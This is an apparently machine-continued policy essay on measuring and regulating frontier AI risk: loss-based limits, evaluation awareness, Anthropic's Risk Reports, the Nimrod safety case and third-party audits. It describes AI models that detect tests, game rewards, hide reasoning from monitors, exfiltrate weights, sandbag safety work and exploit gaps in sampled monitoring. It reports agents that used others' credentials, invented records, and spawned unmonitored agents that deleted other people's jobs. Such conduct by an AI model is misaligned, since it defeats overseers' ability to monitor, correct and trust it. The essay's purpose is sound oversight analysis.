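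Pachocki argues that this number has tracked the arrival of new abilities for years. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at a loss of about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models became far better at cybersecurity and mathematics, and at about 0.76 they began to solve open mathematical problems. Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit on loss could therefore cover dangerous abilities that nobody has yet thought to test for.

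He expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He also thinks AI could bring a burst of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than researchers learn to monitor the resulting models. Developers would therefore promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. He set no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

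Models could reach that range soon. Cotra and Denain (2026) estimate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. Getting from there to 0.70 would take about 17 months at the older rate and about two and a half months at the newer one.

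### What Pachocki concedes

Pachocki lists four weaknesses in the measure. Loss does not correspond to any task people care about. It leaves out progress made after pretraining, including the step-by-step reasoning that has greatly increased what models can do. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, since some of the text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that point, a small fall in loss may bring a large rise in ability, so evenly spaced limits would allow bigger and bigger jumps.

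The remaining weakness is that companies use different test data and different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If one tokenizer divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their losses per token will be 0.8 and 1.0. A limit of 0.9 would stop the first model and allow the second.

Companies could solve that problem by dividing the total by the number of bytes in the file, which is the same for everyone. They would also need shared test data. Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible in at least one case. In a survey of reactions to the proposal, Mowshowitz records that Microsoft's model MAI-2 scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own data, using the same tokenizer. But if every company receives the test data, some of it could end up in a model's training set, and the model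 would then score well from memory.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" but identifies three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The most basic problem is that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The last column shows what would have happened if developers had agreed to keep loss at or above 0.89, a figure chosen here for illustration.

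| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Floor of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Stopped |

The floor would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

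Pachocki's side can partly answer this by saying that a limit on loss restricts what a model could become after more training, as well as what it can do now. GPT-4.5 might have outscored o3 if OpenAI had given it the same reinforcement learning, so there would have been some reason to stop it. But this doesn't address o3, which the limit would have allowed, and passing a dangerous model is a worse error than failing a harmless one. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A floor slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of the progress made in that time.

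Kaplan's next objection is that developers could game the measure by making a model look worse than it is. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the fullest account of this argument. A developer could change the final stage of pretraining, or use a different training objective, in ways that raise the reported loss but leave the finished model just as capable. It could do this without intending to cheat, because a cap makes such choices attractive for ordinary business reasons. The developer would lose almost nothing by reporting a higher loss, since customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss.

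A developer that wanted a lower capability score would have to sell a worse product or lie, and Kaplan thinks an auditor could detect the lie more easily. This is an advantage of testing finished models, but it may be smaller than Kaplan suggests. Capability scores depend on how much computation and which tools a model gets during the test. In its published comparison, Anthropic tested Claude models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's models at their public settings. A developer facing a cap could choose modest settings for the test without harming its product, so a regulator would have to specify the settings too.

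The last drawback is the reverse of what the multitask model describes. If a rule restricts only pretraining, developers will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the rule does not measure. Kaplan thinks this could make models less safe. In reinforcement learning, a model earns rewards for meeting criteria, and if the criteria are faulty, it can learn to pursue the score instead of the intended result, much as the hospitals did. Anthropic uses thousands of these training exercises, so some of them probably have faulty criteria.

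Kaplan's evidence comes from four Claude models that went through later training at about the same time. On Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, the scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This suggests stronger pretraining may help a model absorb its safety training. But the evidence covers only four models from one company, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise it was being tested, so its good score may overstate how well it behaves outside tests.

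Falling loss also carries a risk, because it lets models do more reasoning internally, without writing it down where a monitor could read it. Kaplan accepts this, and acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. He argues that developers can also build stronger monitoring models. That may be right, but it assumes that monitors will improve as fast as the models they check, which Pachocki doubts.

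Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers could use a pause in pretraining to find better ways to train. The first models after the pause could then improve abruptly, and the limit would have delayed the danger but concentrated it.

The two companies disagree less than the headlines suggest. Pachocki wanted limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for finished models, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan also supports Amodei's proposals for a waiting period and for evaluators inside each company, who would check these figures.

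On present evidence, a low loss is better used to trigger closer examination of a model than to decide whether its developer may proceed. Kaplan says loss gives a lower bound on a model's capabilities, not an upper bound, so a high loss is not a good reason to relax scrutiny. The same is true of the computation threshold in the state laws, which most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below.

### Tests that models recognise or outgrow

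Kaplan's alternative relies heavily on testing finished models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes one problem with this, evaluation awareness. More capable models are better at spotting signs that a task is artificial, such as inconsistent data or an obstacle that seems designed to tempt them, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next.

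This can make a test-based target misleading even when the developer is completely honest. Take a target that a model should misbehave in fewer than 1 in 1,000 test tasks. Imagine that the model recognises 80% of the tests, behaves perfectly in those, and misbehaves in 4 out of every 1,000 tasks that it believes are real. Its measured rate is

20% × 0.4% = 0.08%,

which meets the target, while its rate in ordinary use is five times higher. If a later version recognised 95% of the tests, the measured rate would fall to 0.02% with no change in how the model treats real users.

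Tests can also make models look less safe than they are. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about the purpose of a test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use. A regulator might therefore trust such a test to rank models but not trust the exact rate it produces. This is a problem for legal targets, which usually depend on the exact rate.

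The GPT-6.2 system cards, the reports OpenAI published with those models, include tests of whether a model gets around explicit restrictions, hides obstacles from users or takes destructive actions. OpenAI designed these tests to provoke problems it already knew about, so a good result is weaker evidence about problems it has not yet seen.

Tests can also become too easy, which researchers call saturation. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how this happened to MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't honestly score much above 93%. By 2024 the best models scored 88 to 93%, and the differences between them could be due to chance. Humanity's Last Exam, a harder replacement, is also becoming saturated. The best score rose from 13.4% when the test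 came out in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026. In November Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

METR instead measures how long a task a model can complete, based on the time the task takes a human programmer. In early 2026 it estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The range was so wide because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the set. If a law had required extra safeguards at 40 hours, nobody could have said whether the model needed them. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed one estimate from about 14 hours to 8 or 20.

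Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. As of November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues still thought the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

Saturation matters less for tests of what a model can do than for tests of its safeguards. If a threshold requires stronger safeguards once a model can do a certain task, the regulator only needs to know that the model can do it. A perfect score on a safeguard test is harder to interpret. If the safeguards hold in all 3,000 independent attempts to break them, testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. To rule out rates above 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence, they would need about 300,000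 attempts without a failure, and those attempts would have to be as varied as those of real attackers.

### Using several measures

Regulators can reduce gaming by measuring more of the work that matters, but the result depends heavily on the weights they choose. In the example of the safety team, a second measure that gave 2 points for each unit of the neglected work would change nothing, because the original work would still earn 3. At 4 points, the team would abandon the original work. Regulators can avoid both extremes by setting a minimum standard for each kind of work. If they required four units of the original work and six of the neglected work, the team would cut risk by 4 + 12 = 16, compared with 10 under the single target.

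The evidence for this approach is suggestive. English trusts already had several targets when the eye hospital delayed its follow-up appointments, so adding measures does not help if they still leave out an important job. In 2011 the government made the four-hour target one of several indicators of emergency care, but it had relaxed the target to 95% the year before, so it is hard to isolate the effect of using more indicators.

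OpenAI combines fixed tests, monitoring of real use, and AI agents that search for misconduct by changing the task as they go. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data. When the agents find a problem that the fixed tests missed, OpenAI turns it into a new test. This supports using measures that fail in different ways, since adding more fixed tests helps little if a model can recognise them.

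The measures also have to be effective when companies try to get around them. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider a limit on the computation that companies spend on making AI more capable. They want a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way, and that lets the limit slow progress even when companies relabel their work. They would also rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. Pretraining loss does badly by that standard because it missed the gains in capability made by o3.

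### Keeping the tests secret

A regulator can announce what it will test without announcing the questions or the date, as schools do with exams. Bevan and Hood recommend more uncertainty of this kind. Their best evidence that predictable tests fail is that hospitals brought in extra staff for the measurement period, which would have been harder if they had not known when it was. This does not show how well unpredictable tests work.

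For AI, keeping test questions secret mainly prevents a developer from training its model on them. It does much less to prevent evaluation awareness, because a model can recognise an artificial situation it has never seen. OpenAI tries to make tests more realistic by having models continue real conversations with identifying details removed. Even then, a simulated tool response can reveal that the situation is a test.

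Keeping test questions secret also makes the process less fair. A company that loses permission to release a model will want to see the evidence, but once it has seen the questions, the regulator must write new ones. A regulator could publish the subject and the pass mark in advance and release questions after retiring them. It would need a steady budget for replacements, particularly as tests become more expensive to write.

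### Measuring to learn

A regulator can also collect some figures without attaching penalties. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three candidates: the share of its AI research that AI does, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. A company that expected a fine when AI's share of research passed 50% would have a reason to credit more of the work to humans.

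Health care shows that a regulator who removes the pressure to meet targets can lose improvements as well as gaming. England had the harshest penalties, and both the improvements and the gaming were large. Australia introduced a four-hour target in 2009, and its effects varied considerably between states depending on how much each state government emphasized it. Weak pressure may produce more accurate numbers simply because nobody is trying very hard to change them, whether by improving care or by gaming.

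In 2009 New Zealand asked hospitals to deal with 95% of emergency patients within six hours, with no formal penalties but considerable pressure from ministers. By 2012 every health district had met the target or come very close, according to official figures. Gaming still occurred, and *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) studied four organisations to find out why the amount of gaming varied between them and over time. Removing fines is evidently not enough to prevent gaming if managers still fear for their reputations, and AI companies would have similar fears about figures that investors and customers can read.

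A regulator could keep such figures confidential and penalise a developer for false reports but not for unfavourable ones. It would learn most from numbers the developer already uses to run its business, such as internal forecasts of a model's abilities or the budget for responding to misuse. The German banks' interest rates were more informative than the estimates they prepared for their supervisors because the banks needed accurate rates to make money. Regulators would have to use such evidence sparingly, because a company that expects its internal forecasts to count against it will start writing them for the regulator.

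## Writing the self-assessment

In the self-assessment, the developer has to argue from its test results to a conclusion about risk. A regulator cannot judge from test results alone whether a model is safe enough, because the risk also depends on who can use it.

An engineer writing a safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model will not enable a novice to make a pathogen", splits it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists three arguments that AI safety cases typically use: the model lacks the ability to cause the harm, safeguards would prevent it anyway, or the model is unlikely to attempt it.

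These arguments are hard to make about a real model. Anthropic first tried in a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the organisations that use it. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of work, which drew on information from hundreds of people and produced a 60-page report on nine routes to catastrophe. The three standard arguments proved inadequate for current models, which could already do "quite scary things" if nobody monitored them.

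### The steps in one Risk Report

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its *Risk Report: August 2026* rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in February. A model is misaligned, roughly, if its reasoning is unethical, illegal or contrary to the principles its developer gave it, and that reasoning could affect its actions.

The writer of a self-assessment first decides what it covers. Anthropic assessed all its activities as they stood on 15 July, including an unreleased system called Model 2. It considered misaligned models, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it odd to leave out cyberattacks. The coverage also depends on what "catastrophic" means. In its *Risk Report: February 2026*, Anthropic uses the word for the most severe harms, such as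 threats to human existence, and deals with California's definition in separate documents. A Californian official therefore cannot learn from a "low" rating how likely the models are to contribute to an attack that kills 60 people.

The next step is to list the ways harm could happen. For misalignment, Anthropic lists eight, including a model escaping with its own weights, poisoning the training data of its successors, and quietly doing poor work on safety research. The list excludes honest mistakes. Mowshowitz objects that much of the damage at OpenAI before the Hugging Face intrusion was incidental, so a list of deliberate harms could miss the most likely kind.

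Evidence on capabilities comes next. Anthropic uses a test called CoBench to find out whether AI could replace its researchers. In the test, a model diagnoses technical problems that the company's staff have already solved. Model 2 diagnosed 62.8% of them, and Mythos 5 diagnosed 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company concluded Model 2 could not do so, but was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer showed improvements in its models.

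Anthropic's argument about misalignment has eight main claims. The table gives five of them in simplified form, with Mowshowitz's objections.

| Claim | Support | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities | In tests they are bad at reasoning without writing it down and at hiding their actions | A model that recognises the tests could hide its ability |
| Severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely | Earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, and alignment tests | Anthropic knows what it will measure and may have trained towards it |
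| Expected harm from severe misalignment in particular situations is low | Mostly experience with earlier models | The situation could be one in which the model is confident nobody is testing it |
| Safeguards would probably stop a harmful plan | A model would have to think about the plan often, so monitors would notice at least once | Anthropic was slow to notice that one test had given models internet access 141,006 times |
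| The list of threats is sufficient | The eight pathways | Ruling out eight listed threats is weak evidence about unlisted ones |

Anthropic combines claims like these using a simple formula. For each kind of misalignment,

risk = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards miss.

It mostly fills in the terms with words such as "somewhat likely", so a reader cannot recalculate the result. The claims also depend on one another. Suppose two safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. But if neither works against a model with strong covert abilities, and there is a 5% chance that the model has them, the chance that both fail is

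5% + (95% × 1%) ≈ 6%.

Anthropic acknowledges this weakness. If its claim about covert abilities is false, many of the others fail too.

Evidence on safeguards should show how well they work in practice. Anthropic uses AI models to read records of how its staff use Claude. One monitor checks a 25% sample of the exchanges in which Claude works through common coding tools and might take an action with real effects. A second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, and researchers then read around 50 cases a week. In two of Anthropic's tests, the second stage also discarded most of the genuine cases.

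Such a system can still work against a careless model. If the filter keeps 40% of genuine cases, the chance of catching any one harmful action in the sampled traffic is 25% × 40% = 10%, and the chance of catching at least one of 20 is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%.

This assumes that the model cannot choose where to act. A model that could identify unmonitored traffic could take all 20 actions there, with no chance of being caught. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in monitoring.

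The developer must then estimate the risk that remains. Anthropic gives numbers for one threat, a new biological weapon more destructive than COVID-19. According to Mowshowitz, it estimates a 1 to 10% chance that each capable group tries to develop one, a 1 to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5 to 20% chance per decade that someone then releases the weapon, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying the low figures gives 1 in 200,000 for each group, and multiplying the high ones gives 1 in 500. With ten such groups, the range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range Anthropic gives.

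The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. A risk of 1 in 50 per decade works out to a yearly risk about 20 times the illustrative ceiling of 1 in 10,000 used earlier, and 1 in 20,000 per decade works out to a twentieth of that ceiling. These figures seem to describe the threat as a whole, so Anthropic also has to judge how much its own models add. Mowshowitz considers even the top of the range too low, particularly for accidental release.

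Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own experts draft the report, and the company collects criticism from other staff and usually from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust of their decision. Those two bodies must approve the report only if the company's case depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway.

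In August, Anthropic concluded that the benefits of its work justified the risks. The benefits it listed included its safety research, its support for laws such as SB 53, and the example it sets for other companies. Mowshowitz sees some merit in this but points out that Anthropic cannot be objective about whether it should exist. Many of these benefits are also much harder to measure than the risks.

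Finally, a self-assessment should state what would change its conclusion. Anthropic lists four main ways it could be wrong about misalignment. Models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, dangerous traits may appear suddenly as models grow, models may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and some harmful behaviour may appear only in situations it has not tried. These worries are sensible, but Anthropic specifies what result would oblige it to act for few of them. For one pathway, in which a model hides flaws in code to help its successors, Anthropic says it would invest in stronger protection "if required", and Mowshowitz asks it to state when that would be.

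### The Model Report in the EU Code

Signatories of the EU Code of Practice send the AI Office a Model Report, which follows much the same steps but differs in its subject, timing and readers.

| | Anthropic's Risk Report | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The company's models and safeguards on a given date | One model |
| Timing | Every three to six months, up to 30 days after that date | Before the model goes on the market |
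| Readers | The public, with redactions; some staff see the full version | The AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary |
| Conclusion | Whether the benefits justify the risks | Whether the risks are acceptable by the developer's own criteria |
| What would change it | Limitations and plans | Foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail |

The Code also requires a developer to explain how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision. The AI Office receives this explanation before the model is released, which gives it a chance to object. Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but it doesn't have to send that analysis to any official before the release.

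Anthropic's format covers more. Model 2 might never need a Model Report, because Anthropic has no plans to put it on the market, yet employees already use it to develop other models. A report on one model can also miss a fault that affects several, such as a badly configured monitoring system. A law could require both a periodic company-wide report and a shorter argument for each new model that covers only what has changed.

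### Scoring twelve developers' frameworks

A self-assessment also depends on the promises in the developer's frontier AI framework. If the framework does not define acceptable risk, the developer can decide what counts as acceptable after seeing the results.

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from a model of risk management that draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 pairs of developer and criterion, they published a score, the passages that supported it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so that readers could check their judgements.

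Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best commitment any developer had made on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and judging risks | 17% | 39% |

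The gap is largest in governance, where companies can borrow practices from other industries. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero, and seven of the twelve developers scored zero on involving internal auditors. Good risk analysis is harder to copy because even the best frameworks do it poorly. Every developer scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Most scored near zero on looking for unidentified dangers, and their plans against loss of control mainly described research still to be done.

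Vague wording lowered many scores. A developer that writes that it "may consider" a pause has kept its word whether or not it pauses.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring was partly subjective, that they looked for commitments without judging their quality, and that a company might not follow its written commitments. It might also take precautions it has never promised. Anthropic's scores are already out of date because it replaced its framework in February 2026.

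A failure at Anthropic shows how far a company's conduct can diverge from its documents. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on platforms that about 50,000 contractors used to rate its answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic, which scored highest in the study, therefore had one of its main safeguards off for some users while the researchers were grading its promises.

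### The safety case for the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over southern Afghanistan minutes after mid-air refuelling. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence had accepted a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave explained how that safety case had failed.

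Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably escaped during refuelling and reached a duct carrying very hot air. The crew had no means of putting out the fire. The danger came from changes made over many years, which nobody had properly assessed in combination. Engineers had fitted the original duct by 1969, extended the hot-air system around 1979 and added air-to-air refuelling in 1982, during the Falklands War.

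The safety case should have done so. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the design, identified and assessed the hazards in the first two phases. A project team at the Ministry of Defence commissioned the work and dealt with the hazards BAE left unresolved. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

BAE left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. At a meeting with its customer in 2004, it presented the task as complete and did not disclose those figures. QinetiQ supported the work without reading BAE's reports. The project team then classed the risk of fire from the hot-air duct as "tolerable", although nobody had assessed it adequately. A duct on another Nimrod ruptured that November, but the project team did not reopen the safety case in time.

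Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. The finished document then reassured others because it looked like the result of a thorough search for danger. Haddon-Cave still recommended safety cases, but wanted them to be shorter and written with the people who operate the equipment. He suggested calling them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong.

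### Warning signs in AI documents

The Nimrod's history suggests several signs of a bad self-assessment that outside readers can look for. The most serious is a conclusion fixed in advance, which they may be able to detect from changes to the standard. Before the August report, Anthropic narrowed its threshold for new biological weapons. The old threshold covered models that would significantly help an attacker, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. The new one covers only models that can functionally replace scarce human experts, so a model that halved the time experts needed could cross the old threshold but not the new one.

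A company can have good reasons to clarify a threshold, and Anthropic disclosed the change. It also raised its rating for misalignment, which it probably wouldn't have done if it only wanted a reassuring answer. But Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. A regulator could guard against this by requiring the developer to report the result under both the old and new thresholds.

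Another sign is a rating that does not follow from the argument. Anthropic wrote that its evidence on misalignment probably still supported a rating of "very low", but that it chose "low" because of greater uncertainty. Yet one of its eight claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low". The total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so "low" was already the lowest rating the argument could support. The rating is defensible, but Anthropic misdescribed how strong its case was.

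Readers should also check how much of a favourable conclusion depends on unfinished work. BAE hid the number of open hazards from its customer. Anthropic published the limits of its monitoring and described its failures in detail. In one case, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task with access to sensitive computers, and old settings let it start other agents that nobody monitored. Anthropic found out after an agent deleted other people's computing jobs. In another case, training errors exposed models' written reasoning to the process that rewards them, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. This affected about 5.1% of the relevant training episodes for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had believed it had fixed nearly all such errors.

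Disclosing these problems is much better than hiding them, but readers still have to check whether the conclusion accounts for them. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic several times concedes a version of an objection without changing its conclusion.

Relying on a good record is another sign, and AI developers have less excuse for it than the RAF did. The Nimrod's thirty years of flight were real evidence about the aircraft, though poor evidence about the risk of a rare fire after it had been changed. Anthropic relies on experience with earlier Claude models, but a new model may differ from them in the very abilities that matter.

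The last sign is that the document describes a different system from the one people use. Haddon-Cave found that the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod were not involved enough. Anthropic's February report did not consider the contractors' platforms, although the filters on those platforms were off when it was published. Someone who ran them might have noticed the omission. Such gaps are harder to spot in a long document, and the August report is 186 pages long.

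### Whether writing it down helps

Defenders of the self-assessment can reply that even a bad written argument gives critics something to find fault with. If Anthropic had announced only that its models were safe, nobody could have pointed out the inconsistency in its rating.

Some criticism has led to corrections. A sentence in Anthropic's 2026 report on Mythos Preview appeared to claim that the company could see how to fix alignment failures in future models generally. After a critic called the text misleading, Anthropic explained that it had meant only the failures it had found in Mythos Preview, and rewrote the sentence. This small correction removed an unsupported assurance about far more powerful systems. In the edited version, Anthropic rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

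Other critics have challenged the reasoning itself. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, questioned Anthropic's claim that its tests would probably have revealed a seriously misaligned Mythos Preview. METR found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It later agreed that the risk described in August was low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

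Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to judge whether the August report was honest. According to iXBT, the model found the report mostly candid but one section more reassuring than the full record justified. It also objected that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. A model reviewing its own developer is hardly independent, but its comments revealed an omission that readers could not have seen.

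Regular reports also force a company to revisit its earlier judgements. In August Anthropic raised its February rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low" because of the missing filters. Its search of the affected conversations with Claude Sonnet 5 produced 1,197 suspicious transcripts, 757 of them from its own teams. Anthropic found no clear malicious use, but said the discovery of the missing filters made other unknown problems more likely.

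Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of Risk Reports but now thinks they are valuable, largely because Anthropic voluntarily disclosed embarrassing failures. A law that punished every admitted failure might end such disclosures. Publication also has limits. Readers of the February report could criticise the evidence Anthropic presented, but they could not have known about the contractors' platforms, because the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logs that would have shown they were off.

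## Having outsiders check the self-assessment

Readers of Anthropic's February Risk Report could not have found the missing filters, but an outsider with access to the company's systems might have. That outsider can check whether the developer's statements are true, whether it followed its own framework, or whether the framework is good enough.

### Truth, compliance and adequacy

Suppose a developer reports that it monitors a quarter of the work its models do inside the company. To check that this is true, an outsider compares the monitor's records with the total traffic. To check compliance, the outsider reads the developer's framework. If the developer promised there to monitor all internal use, the 25% figure is evidence of a breach, even though it is accurate. To check adequacy, the outsider must decide whether monitoring a quarter of the work is enough to catch a model that is trying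 to sabotage its developer. That depends on how well the model can hide its actions and how much damage it could do before anyone noticed.

Statements of fact are the easiest to check because an outsider can sample them. If 10 of a report's 200 checkable statements are false, a random sample of 40 has about a 90% chance of including at least one false statement. The checker must still look for evidence in the right place. For example, with no logs to read, someone checking Anthropic's filters would have had to send test requests through the contractors' platforms.

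Checking compliance takes more interpretation because frameworks contain phrases such as "may consider". Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that a reviewer could turn the framework into a list of specific controls and check that each is in place. Adequacy is the hardest to judge because there is no agreed list to check against and the reviewer needs an independent view of the risk.

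| Check | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Partly | Only where it bears on compliance | Only where it bears on compliance or adequacy |
| Compliance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adequacy | No | No | Yes |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) notes that the Illinois audit has no equivalent in California or New York. The Illinois General Assembly's text requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with one section of the act, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. That section requires the developer to follow its framework and bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor has some responsibility for checking the truth of those statements as well. The duty to report serious incidents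 is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check that the developer reported them all.

The FRONTIER Act would require a similar yearly audit of large developers and would have licensed verifiers judge adequacy at the very largest. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a verifier reports to the developer and the Department of Commerce at the same time, at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to say how it will address any problems, and the verifier has seven days to say whether that is enough. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

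The bill does not expressly require a developer to follow the verifier's recommendations in less urgent cases. It requires officials to write rules on when a finding of inadequacy makes corrective action mandatory.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, as companies in most industries do. An auditor who wants to keep the work has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when a regulator changes that arrangement.

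Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent the readings to the state regulator. On paper the rules were strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

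The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half under a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
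- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers calculated for each pollutant

(auditor's reading − re-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of the re-check readings,

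and averaged the results. The standard deviation measures how much readings normally vary, so dividing by it puts different pollutants on one scale. If an auditor reported 80 units of a pollutant, the re-check found 110, and the standard deviation was 50, the score for that pollutant would be −0.6.

Late in the second year, the researchers also re-checked some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. Auditors there had reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations too low on average. In 29% of cases, they reported a reading as within the legal limit when it was above it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones.

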